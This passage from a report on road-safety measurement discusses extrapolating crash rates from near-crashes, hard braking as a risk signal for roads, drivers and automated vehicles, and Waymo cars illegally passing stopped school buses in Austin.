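| −0.1 | 0.1% | 4 |
| −0.15 | 0.01% | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The zero appears because a negative shape parameter gives the curve an end point. At −0.2, that point falls exactly at contact, so the formula gives a crash zero probability.

These curves differ little over the encounters that the engineer can observe. In the median hour, the lowest PET is 1.85 seconds with a shape of 0 and 1.86 seconds with a shape of −0.2. The cut-off for the tenth of hours with the closest encounters moves only from 1.10 to 1.28 seconds. A fit to 100 hours of data typically estimates the shape to within about ±0.14, a range that covers most of the shapes in the table.

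A published crash rate from this method therefore means little without its uncertainty interval. When an engineer reports four crashes a year, the data may fit 25 a year, or one every three years, almost equally well. A forecast of zero may result from a fitted shape parameter that is slightly too negative, so it is not evidence of safety. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many hours of data. The forecast still has to be checked against a count of real crashes.

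Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, made that comparison at five signal-controlled junctions in Leeds. They simulated the traffic instead of filming it because planners want forecasts for junctions not yet built. They simulated one hour of the morning peak five times with each of two models of driver behaviour. One model follows fixed rules, and the other was trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. They took the lowest two-dimensional TTC from each conflict and used a variant of the method that fits a generalised Pareto curve to every value beyond a threshold, instead of using one value per period. They scaled the result up to a year and compared it with police records for 2021 to 2023.

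Extrapolating from the learned model's conflicts gave crash forecasts in line with the recorded crashes. The rule-based model's conflicts gave no meaningful forecast, presumably because Liu and colleagues had not tuned its behaviour to each junction. Counting the crashes in the learned simulation also predicted the real number poorly. The learned model apparently reproduced near misses realistically but not collisions.

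This is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. One junction has few crashes in three years, so its true crash rate is uncertain and a wide range of forecasts would fit the data. In addition, the curve predicts contact of any kind, whereas police records omit many minor collisions. In the 100-Car data, the police heard about only 10 of the 34 collisions with another vehicle. If reporting in Leeds is similar, a correct forecast of contacts should be well above the police count.

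Jiao and colleagues use the same theory in their learned risk score, but to rank encounters by danger.

All these extrapolations assume that a crash is a more extreme version of the encounters used to fit the curve. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* describes a test of that assumption, which applied extreme value statistics to the 100-Car data and found a severe discrepancy involving near-crashes in which the participant almost hit the vehicle ahead. Guo and colleagues' counts suggest why. Participants reacted in all 377 near-crashes of this type for which they tabulated a reaction, but did nothing in nine of the 14 crashes. A curve fitted to the near-crashes describes how close drivers come when they react, but contains no information about how often they fail to react.

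### Whether mild events resemble serious crashes

Ronald Knipling, a truck-safety researcher and co-author of the 100-Car report, thinks this difference undermines much of the research on near-crashes. In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, he argues that serious crashes differ in kind from the mild events that sensors pick up, and that researchers' choice of triggers determines the mix of mild events. He compared 915 events from instrumented trucks with a national US sample of truck crashes that caused injury or death. The truck driver made no avoidance manoeuvre in 43.8% of the serious crashes but in only 1.5% of the sensor events. Falling asleep at the wheel was the immediate cause of 3.8% of the crashes and one of the 915 events.

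A signal built from evasive manoeuvres can even fall when crash risk rises. In another truck study that Knipling cites, the risk of a sensor event was 1.9 times as high when observers rated drivers as less fatigued. Alert drivers brake and swerve to avoid crashes, which sleeping drivers can't do. A haulage company that set its shifts by these events might therefore conclude that tiredness makes drivers safer. Not every study shows this reversal, and in the 100-Car study drowsiness was more common before near-crashes than in ordinary driving. This inconsistency supports Knipling's complaint that the results depend on which events researchers collect.

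Guo and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argue that the driver's reaction determines the outcome of a dangerous situation but isn't part of its cause, so the same distraction can lead to a near-crash if the driver looks up in time and a crash if the driver doesn't. Knipling replies that absent or faulty reactions account for about 65% of the known driver errors in the national truck-crash sample, so a theory of crash causes can't leave them out. Guo's defence is reasonable if the aim is to identify which conditions lead to dangerous situations, but it doesn't help with forecasting crashes, because the forecast depends on how often drivers fail to react properly.

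Knipling's evidence about types of crash is less convincing. *The Heterogeneity Principle*, a later paper by Knipling and af Wåhlberg, points out that 54% of the 100-Car crashes but only 8% of the near-crashes involved a single moving vehicle, including those that hit an obstacle or a parked car. They consider this enough to show that near-crashes don't represent crashes. Yet of those 37 single-vehicle crashes, 25 were low-force contacts and only two were reported to the police. Of the 12 crashes of all types that were reported, eight involved the vehicle ahead or behind, as did 59% of the near-crashes. Twelve is a small sample, but Knipling and af Wåhlberg themselves cite similar figures from the larger SHRP2 recordings, where rear-end collisions were 54% of the most severe crashes and 12% of the minor contacts. In type of collision, near-crashes may therefore resemble serious crashes more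 than they resemble minor contacts.

There is stronger evidence that the causes of crashes vary with severity. By one estimate, drivers were drowsy in 3% of crashes without injury, 8% of those with injuries and 15% of fatal ones. Alcohol and speeding also become more common as severity rises. A fleet that studied only its mild events would underestimate how much drowsiness, alcohol and speeding contribute to severe crashes.

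A more recent reply, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), comes from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence at Virginia Tech. Reviewers rated 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes by severity, and researchers compared them with crashes and with ordinary driving. The researchers concluded that near-crashes can inform safety models for high-severity and moderate-severity events, but left extreme crashes to future research. Knipling's objection is strongest for extreme crashes. He accepts that a specific kind of event can stand in for a specific kind of crash, such as hard braking for collisions with the vehicle ahead. The dispute is therefore mostly about pooling different kinds of event into one count.

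### Correcting the count by scenario

Pooling different types of near-crash can exaggerate the benefit of an automated driving system. *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment* (Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan, 2025) reports about 115 near-crashes for each severe crash in SHRP2 when the participant was closing on the vehicle ahead, but about 16 when one vehicle turned across another's path. Each turning near-crash therefore corresponds to about seven times as many severe crashes as a near-crash with the vehicle ahead.

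Suppose that human drivers covering a fleet's mileage would have 1,150 near-crashes with the vehicle ahead and 160 while turning. At the SHRP2 ratios, each group corresponds to ten severe crashes. If an automated system prevents 80% of the events in the first group but only 10% of those in the second, near-crashes fall by 71%, from 1,310 to 374, while severe crashes fall by only 45%, from 20 to 11. The company could correct its estimate by dividing the near-crashes in each scenario by that scenario's ratio and then adding the results.

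The correction still assumes that the system prevents the same share of near-crashes and severe crashes within each scenario. Bärgman and colleagues warn that this may be false and that the two can even move in opposite directions. A system might prevent many near-crashes by keeping a longer gap, yet cause severe crashes that a human would have avoided. Ratios from human driving don't capture this effect, because they describe how often human reactions fail.

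Engineers sometimes simulate crashes by altering recordings of uneventful driving until the vehicles collide, then test whether a safety system would have prevented the crash. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) found that crashes generated this way were less severe than real ones and gave inaccurate estimates of a system's benefit. It also found that drivers look away from the road less often, and for less time, as time to collision falls. Recordings of drivers who avoided a crash may therefore underrepresent long glances away from the road at critical moments.

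### What carries over to automated vehicles

Every near-crash requires someone to make an evasive manoeuvre. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) presented this as a reason to study near-crashes, since each one shows a driver avoiding a crash. But an automated car that never detects an obstacle won't try to avoid it. The car either hits the obstacle or passes it at normal speed, and neither outcome is a near-crash unless another road user swerves. Near-crash counts may therefore exclude the car's worst failures.

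Human driving already shows a mild form of this mismatch between near-crashes and crashes. Drivers in the 100-Car study had nine crashes but only six near-crashes with objects or obstacles, and three crashes but no near-crashes while reversing. Counting only near-crashes would have ranked reversing among the safest things these drivers did.

Undetected obstacles can make a crash forecast much too low. Suppose a car meets ten million obstacles and detects all but 100. It hits one of those it detects and 20 of those it doesn't, and avoids the other 80 by luck, perhaps because a pedestrian steps back in time. That makes 21 crashes, but a curve fitted perfectly to the detected encounters would predict one. Smoother braking could remove every near-crash from the log but prevent at most one of the 21 crashes.

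The 80 lucky escapes are still near misses, since a small change in timing would have caused harm. Dingus and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, the "proximity event", in which two road users come extraordinarily close and neither responds, apparently because they are unaware of the danger. Human reviewers could identify these on video, but a company that computes TTC or PET from its car's own list of detected objects can't, because the list omits the pedestrian the car failed to detect.

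How much this matters depends on whether missed detections have the same causes as late ones. A car that detects a pedestrian one second late will brake hard, and the log will record a near-crash. If poor lighting or unusual clothing sometimes delays detection and sometimes prevents it, a cluster of late detections is a useful warning of missed ones. But if the software discards a whole category of object, or has never learned to recognise it, there may be no late detections.

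Operators can look for the missing events by rerunning stored camera and lidar data through a slower, more capable model to find objects the car overlooked. They can also search for moments when other people braked, swerved or sounded a horn near a car that didn't react. A roadside sensor, like the lidar that Shang and Li mounted in New York, records the pedestrian whether or not the car does. Any of these methods could recover some of the 80 lucky escapes, provided that it doesn't overlook the same things as the car.

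Researchers have begun to apply extreme value methods to data from automated vehicles. Salah and colleagues describe work from 2025 and 2026 in which Anis and colleagues estimated short-term crash risk from movements that automated vehicles recorded, including near misses with roadside infrastructure. Their models are hierarchical, so they estimate many locations together and use data from all of them to inform each estimate. This helps stabilize the shape parameter, but only if the locations have similar tails. Researchers can use this approach to find dangerous streets, with automated cars as moving sensors. That doesn't mean a company can use it to certify a car's own software, whose detection failures would be missing from the data.

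For that purpose, a large operator could repeat Guo's test on its own fleet. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its 271 million driverless miles come to about 180 such crashes. Waymo could sort them by scenario and count the near-crashes of the same kind that its cars logged beforehand, using the same software release where there is enough data. If near-crashes in a scenario became more frequent before crashes did, that would be evidence that they give warning. If few or no near-crashes preceded the crashes, Waymo would know that a low near-crash count in that scenario is not evidence of safety.

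## Hard braking as a sign of crash risk

A hard-braking event is a deceleration beyond a set threshold, often 3 m/s², which takes nearly 7 mph off a car's speed in one second. Counting these events requires only a record of the vehicle's speed, while near-crash research requires video, radar and people to review the recordings. A phone or an ordinary car can log hard braking, so map companies, insurers and fleet operators all count it.

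People use hard-braking counts to argue that a road, a driver, or a piece of driving software is dangerous. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others. A careful driver who crosses a badly designed junction every morning may brake hard more often than a careless driver on empty roads. Someone using the counts could then correctly identify the junction as dangerous but wrongly rank the careful driver as more dangerous than the careless one.

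### Dangerous roads

The best evidence concerns roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. The team, from Google Research and three universities, included Feng Guo, who had earlier set out when near-crashes can be used in place of crashes.

The braking data came from drivers navigating with Google Maps through Android Auto, which shows a phone's apps on the car's display. Android Auto takes its speed readings from the wheels. Google's *A smoother ride and a more detailed Map thanks to AI* explains that a phone's motion sensors are less reliable, because dropping the phone or tossing it into a cupholder can look like hard braking. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, a summary by two of the researchers, Arora and Li (2026), gives the threshold for hard braking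 as a deceleration of 3 m/s².

The team matched hard braking from September 2025 with ten years of crashes, about 1.7 million, on some 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. On California's local roads, cars braked hard about once every 33 miles, and there were roughly 4,000 hard-braking events for each reported crash. On the state's controlled-access highways, the ratio was closer to 600 to one, so raw counts of hard braking can't be used to compare crash risk across road types.

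Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. Li and colleagues describe the crash data in this comparison as monthly, so they probably compared September's braking with a typical month's crashes. Over the whole decade the gap would be much smaller, because the segments they analysed averaged about ten crashes each.

To test whether the two go together, the researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts. It gives each segment an expected number of crashes:

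vehicle-miles × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

The *x*s are features of the segment, such as its type, its number of lanes, whether it has a ramp, and the logarithm of its braking rate. Fitting the model gives the coefficients, βs. The model also allows crash counts to vary more around the expected number than a simple Poisson model would, as these counts did.

| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
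| Coefficient on the log of the braking rate | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Crash rate when braking doubles | +17% | +1.4% |
| Crash rate when braking rises tenfold | +70% | +5% |
| Crash rate when the segment has a ramp | +68% | +246% |

The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, so the percentages for braking assume a natural logarithm. With base 10, doubling the braking rate would go with only 7% more crashes in Virginia and 0.6% more in California. If crashes rose in proportion to braking, the coefficient on the natural logarithm would be 1, but it is far lower in both states.

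### Significant but weak

Both coefficients are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them if braking and crashes were unrelated. But significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so even a tiny effect can be distinguished from zero with 100,000 segments. If there were only 1,000 segments, California's standard error would be about 0.07, too large to distinguish a coefficient of 0.02 from zero.

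Suppose two California segments are identical except that one has twice the braking rate of the other. If the model predicts ten crashes in a decade on the segment with less braking, it predicts 10.14 on the other. Counts that average ten commonly range from 7 to 13, so the segment with more braking would have more crashes only about 51% of the time, ignoring ties. With Virginia's coefficient, the figure is about 65%.

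The paper's graphs make the link between hard braking and crashes look stronger than its regression does. When the researchers sorted road segments into ten groups by braking rate, average crash rates rose across the groups on every type of road in both states. But each point averages more than a thousand segments, which hides how much crash rates vary between individual segments. Unlike the regression, the graphs also don't adjust for ramps or lanes. An agency that already has a map of these features may learn less from braking data than the graphs suggest.

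Some of the weakness may come from the data, because one month on a quiet road gives a noisy braking rate, and noise in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient towards zero. Noise doesn't obviously explain why California's coefficient is less than a tenth of Virginia's. Li and colleagues suggested differences in traffic, infrastructure and driving habits as reasons, but did not test them.

The paper's case study is a short stretch of freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area where US-101 meets Interstate 880 (labelled US-880 there). Traffic joining from one freeway crosses traffic leaving for the other within about 100 metres. The segment had more than 80 crashes in ten years, or about one every six weeks. Its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for California freeways and in the top 1% of all segments in the state.

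Arora and Li introduce this segment by its high crash rate and then report its braking, so the example doesn't test whether braking data would have flagged it without a decade of crash reports, although they present it that way. The top 1% contains about 1,000 of the California segments in the analysis, and it would be more useful to know how many of them are dangerous. With the regression's coefficient for California, 70 times the braking raises the expected crash rate by only 9%, while the presence of a ramp more than triples it.

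The main limitation the researchers state is that the braking data came from one recent month and the crash data from the years before it. The study can therefore detect only causes that stay fairly stable, such as the layout of a junction. It also can't show that braking gives advance warning, because nearly all of the crashes happened before the braking was recorded. To show that, a study would have to rank roads by one year's braking and count the next year's crashes.

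In *The Harsh Truth*, La Grotteria, Santi and colleagues (2026) used 3.4 million hard-braking and hard-acceleration events to compare street designs in Milan. After adjustment for traffic, speed limit, width and lanes, streets with painted cycle lanes scored 19.5% higher for harsh driving than streets with physically separated cycle paths. They did not compare these scores with crashes. If crashes rose with harsh driving at the rate they rose with hard braking in Virginia, the difference would mean about 4% more crashes. At California's rate, it would mean 0.4% more. La Grotteria and colleagues warn that even small differences are statistically significant in samples this large.

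### Dangerous drivers

Arora and Li say that their results support no conclusions about "location-independent driving behavior risk", so scoring drivers requires other evidence. Some comes from a study of 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia, whose cars carried accelerometers and cameras for 18 months. In *Do elevated gravitational-force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes?*, Simons-Morton, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between a driver's rate of sudden movements, such as hard braking and swerving, and the driver's rate of crashes and near-crashes. This accounts for 36% of the variation between drivers. But a near-crash by definition involves a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so some of the same hard braking counts in both rates.

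Tesla scores drivers in this way and uses the result to price car insurance in many US states. Tesla's *Safety Score* publishes the formula, now in version 3.0, which the company derived from 26.5 billion miles of driving. With the numbers rounded, predicted collisions per million miles are

0.328 × 1.259^B × 1.008^T × 1.002^F × 1.181^D × 1.030^N × 1.040^S × 1.011^U,

and the score is 118.8 − 57.4 × predicted collisions. A driver with zero on every factor scores 100.

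Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines the hard-braking factor, B, for version 2.2 as time spent slowing at more than 0.3 g divided by time spent slowing at more than 0.1 g, expressed as a percentage. Version 2.2 also capped most of the factors, and Tesla's list of changes for version 3.0 doesn't mention the caps. The table combines the new multipliers with the old caps to show how much each factor could matter.

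| Factor | Multiplier per percentage point | Cap | Multiplier at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking (B) | 1.259 | 5.2% | 3.3 |
| Late-night driving (N) | 1.030 | 14.2% | 1.5 |
| Speeding (S) | 1.040 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Driving unbuckled (U) | 1.011 | 31.7% | 1.4 |
| Driver assistance shut off after ignored warnings (D) | 1.181 in total | yes or no | 1.2 |
| Following too closely (F) | 1.002 | 63.2% | 1.1 |
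| Aggressive turning (T) | 1.008 | 13.2% | 1.1 |

Hard braking has the largest effect on the score. A driver who brakes hard for 2% of braking time and has zero on every other factor gets 0.52 predicted collisions per million miles and a score of 89. At 5.2%, the score falls to 56. Tailgating has very little effect on the score, though it may still be dangerous. People who tailgate have to brake hard, so the hard-braking factor may already capture much of the risk.

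Crash risk depends on both time and place, as Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) points out, but Tesla's formula accounts only for the hour. Dividing hard braking by all braking helps somewhat, since city drivers do more of both, but it doesn't correct for junctions that force drivers to stop suddenly.

Paying people to brake gently also changes how they drive. They may leave a longer gap, which is what Tesla wants, or they may accelerate through a yellow light. InsideEVs reported that owners complained about losing points for stopping at yellow lights. Version 2.2 ignored hard braking when newer cars detected a yellow light, but still counted it if the cameras missed the light.

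Version 3.0 adds a second score that also counts miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's system that steers and brakes while a human watches. FSD miles automatically receive 100, regardless of how well the software drove. A driver who scores 80 driving manually and uses FSD for half of the distance therefore gets a combined score of 90.

There appears to be no published independent check of whether the score predicts a driver's later collisions. The nearest outside evidence is Tesla's insurance results, which are inconclusive. S&P Global reports that Tesla's claims came to 100.4% of its premiums in 2025, compared with 61.5% for all US private car insurance. Low prices or expensive repairs could explain the gap as easily as poor prediction. Also, $725 million of Tesla's nearly $1.4 billion in premiums came from California, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Premiums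 Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry* (2026), and Tesla doesn't use the score to set prices there. A real test would compare later claims among drivers with different scores but similar mileage and routes.

### Dangerous software

Researchers have plenty of braking data for automated vehicles but few crashes to compare it with. SHOW, an EU-funded project, ran automated shuttles in cities across Europe. In *Evaluating Safety Performance of Automated Shuttles Through Hard Braking Analysis*, Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis studied ten of the sites, where the shuttles recorded 4,820 decelerations above 3 m/s² over 1,796 site-days (a site-day is one day of operation at one site).

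The average was 2.7 hard-braking events a day, but almost no site was close to it. Linköping in Sweden had fewer than 0.1 a day, and Klagenfurt in Austria had more than 15. A 1 km/h rise in average speed was associated with 34% more hard braking. Days with more variable acceleration also had more hard braking, but this is partly circular because hard braking itself makes acceleration more variable.

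At equal speed and acceleration variance, the model still estimated Klagenfurt's rate at about 480 times Linköping's. Sekadakis and colleagues think road design, traffic density, pedestrian numbers and local operating practices explain the gap, but they measured none of these. The site effect would also include any differences in vehicles or software. The counts are per day, so they don't adjust for how far each site's shuttles drove. Klagenfurt's higher rate could reflect badly tuned shuttles or competent driving among many more pedestrians.

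Tesla cites hard-braking rates to argue that its FSD software is safe. *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for European approval of FSD, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. In North America in the summer of 2025, FSD had 0.77 braking events above 3 m/s² per 1,000 highway miles, compared with 1.85 for manual driving. Off the highway, FSD had 3.05 and manual driving had 16.31, so the FSD rate was 81% lower.

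The dashboard also has crash data, which makes it more informative than the shuttle study. Crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag or similar restraint were 45% less frequent with FSD on highways, and 40% to 69% less frequent on the three other classes of road. Hard braking and crashes both fell, but off the highway hard braking fell by more than crashes did on any class of road, so a company that had only the braking figures would have overestimated the benefit.

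Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which affect when people choose to switch FSD on. A human also supervises FSD. If the driver sees trouble, takes over and brakes hard, the event could count as manual driving unless Tesla attributes events in the seconds after a takeover to FSD, as it does for collisions.

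### Why an automated car brakes hard

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 12 m/s (27 mph) when a pedestrian steps into the road 36 m ahead. If the car brakes at once, it can stop in time by braking at 2 m/s², and no hard-braking event appears in the log. If the software takes 1.5 seconds to recognise the pedestrian, 18 m remain and the car has to brake at 4 m/s².

If a cyclist swerves into the car's path 18 m ahead and the car brakes immediately, it again needs to decelerate at 4 m/s² to stop in time. The same is true if the software mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a child at that distance. All three cases produce the same hard-braking trace, but in the first the car reacted late, in the second it responded well to someone else's mistake, and in the third it had no need to stop.

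Hard braking is a warning about the software if the car reacted late, since a slightly longer delay could mean a collision. But it is evidence that the software works if the car was responding well to a cyclist. Hard braking can also reduce harm when it doesn't prevent a crash, as when a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked hard before hitting a child who had run into the road.

Stopping for the plastic bag can cause a rear-end crash, so *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) treats unintended braking by an automatic emergency system as a hazard in its own right. In the paper's example, such braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. This standard is strict because most unnecessary stops don't end in a crash. A company can meet it by making its software slower to brake, but must then check that the car still stops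 for pedestrians.

In a simulator, engineers can find out whether braking was needed by rerunning the scene without it. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) explains that this is harder with recordings from real roads, because measurements of the scene are uncertain and the human driver may also have reacted, changing what happened next. Companies often ask people to judge whether the braking was necessary, but these judgements are subjective.

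Simulation doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because someone still has to define an unnecessary stop. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that tests driving software among simulated pedestrians, measures the share of braking events in which no pedestrian crossed. This helps identify software that stops for dangers that don't exist, but it also penalises a car that slows for a child who runs to the kerb and stops there, which most people would call good driving.

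An operator with full recordings can at least work out whether the object existed, when it first became visible, and how long the car took to respond. Counting late reactions separately, per mile and by type of road, would give something close to a near-miss rate for the software. Stops for other people's mistakes would reflect the streets the fleet uses more than the software. So regulators will learn more about software from California's rule on reporting hard braking if the reports include causes and mileage as well as events.

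## Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off students. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the driver's side) is extended, because children may be about to cross. A driverless car that fails to stop can endanger a child without braking hard or coming close to anyone. None of the Waymo cars hit anyone. Most of the public evidence comes from cameras on the buses.

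### From one video to a recall

The first case to become public was in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how a car with no one in the driver's seat came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. The car then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the news and opened an inquiry on 17 October. It had one incident on file, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so it judged that there had very likely been others.

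The Atlanta incident led the Austin school district to check its own footage. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that they found a series of violations no bus driver had reported (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district had documented 19 violations by late November and 20 by early December. The Robot Report quotes a district letter saying that in one case the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to suspend service for four hours each morning and evening, when school buses are busiest. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and declined.

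Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the 3,067 affected vehicles. The violations continued, and the district had counted about two dozen by January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported a further case on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix.

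That doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. Waymo's weekly mileage also more than doubled, so the number of violations could have risen even if the rate fell. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA marked the total and the number of incidents from the manufacturer as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing.

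Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is mildly encouraging, but part of that period was the summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them, opened its own investigation in January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings about an incident on 12 January.

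A Waymo car with nobody inside was travelling towards a school bus on a four-lane road with no central barrier, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent a query to remote assistance staff on whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed.

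School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presents human error as the settled cause, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The agent's mistake also doesn't explain why the car needed the agent's help.

A log that recorded the agent's answer as fact would show a car that stopped, checked and then correctly passed a bus with no active signals. Someone would have to review the video to find the error. The number of questions that cars send to remote staff could also be a useful signal, since more questions about school buses would suggest that the software was having trouble with them, but the public can't see that number. Senator Markey's office asked seven operators, including Waymo, how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it.

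### What Waymo's own monitoring caught

Most public information about Waymo's monitoring comes from its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The report traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which went into wide use in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

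Waymo's "field monitoring" found the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. No citation followed. In October, engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with extended stop arms, and the analysis led them to the cause. Waymo was therefore counting these events, and the count served as a surrogate safety signal by helping it find a fault before anyone was hurt.

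It is less clear whether Waymo would have acted without outside pressure. The first known case happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident, but the recall report doesn't identify them as the same event. It also doesn't define field monitoring, which might include following the news. The report doesn't give the date in October when the analysis began, so the analysis may have started after NHTSA's inquiry. The report links only 12 citations to the fault, all from before the fix was complete, and doesn't explain the district's other cases.

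On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how the company had first learned of each incident. Waymo's answer could settle the matter, but it may never become public. After a later crash in Santa Monica, NHTSA published Waymo's replies to similar questions with every answer blanked out.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, raised a related problem in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, before the NTSB published its findings. He argues that if the behaviour was old, Waymo should have noticed it earlier, and if it was new, the company's many safe miles with previous software had failed to predict it. The recall report supports the second explanation, which illustrates the trouble with pooling miles across software releases. But a "rise" in the rate suggests that earlier software occasionally passed stopped buses too.

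### A broken rule as a warning

The signals in the earlier sections would have missed many of these incidents. A car that passes a bus smoothly produces no hard-braking event. If no child is in the road, time-to-collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) can't be calculated, and a car without a driver can't have a disengagement. Passing the bus is still illegal because a child hidden behind it could step out at any moment. A count of violations therefore includes the times when the car hit nobody only because no child stepped out.

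Such a count may not predict harm, because the link between infractions and crashes that RAND relied on comes from human drivers. A person who passes a school bus may not have noticed it, and the same inattention could lead them to hit a child. The Waymo cars in the recall report had detected the bus and yielded to it before wrongly driving on. Waymo argues that the cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed. If so, a violation by one of its cars is less dangerous than the same violation by a distracted human.

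The absence of collisions is weak evidence for this argument. By the rule of three, 25 passings without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as 12% per passing. The risk for human drivers is presumably far lower, so these passings can't show whether Waymo cars or human drivers are more dangerous when they pass a stopped bus.

A company could find some violations in its own logs by searching for moments when a car recognised an extended stop arm and kept moving. A camera on the bus also records violations where the car failed to recognise the arm.

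Outside observers can miss violations too. Austin's cameras cover only Austin's buses, and Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see a violation. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, and the Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented cases. These counts partly reflect how closely each district was looking, so they can't show where Waymo's cars behave best.

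### The comparison with human drivers

When it announced the recall, Waymo said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, again said its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. The Austin footage seems at first to support this, since humans committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations the district recorded that school year and drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January.

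But humans also drive nearly all the vehicles in Austin. A fair comparison needs a rate for each group:

violations ÷ encounters with a stopped bus whose signals are active.

Suppose the cameras recorded 5,000 violations by human drivers and 25 by Waymo cars. Waymo would have the lower rate only if its cars made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If they made up one in 2,000, Waymo's rate would be ten times the human one. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse, but his estimate also depends on a guess about exposure.

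Waymo can count its own encounters with school buses, and it told Education Week that its cars handle thousands each week. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the Austin district calculated 1.5 violations a week. Dividing that by Waymo's figure would give a misleading rate (one violation in about 3,300 encounters, if the true figure were 5,000), because the violations are from one city and the encounters are from all of them. Some of those encounters may also involve buses that are moving or have their signals off. NHTSA asked for the relevant number, how often each car had met a stopped school bus.

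The district could use its existing cameras to count the human drivers who stop as well as those who don't. The comparison would also have to match road type and vehicle position, since a driver queuing behind a stopped car has little chance to break the law. It would have to separate Waymo's results by software release too. Waymo's safety board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

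Koopman points out that a human who committed dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence, though this is partly unfair to Waymo because its fleet drives as much as a large number of people. His stronger comparison is with the drivers caught by Austin's cameras, only about 2% of whom reoffend. Unlike a ticket, which corrects one driver at most, a software fix should correct every car in the fleet, so violations after a fix suggest that Waymo had not found all the causes.

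### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue of traffic and ran into the road between that car and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. About 40 feet earlier, it had passed from a 15 mph zone into a 25 mph zone. It braked but struck her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

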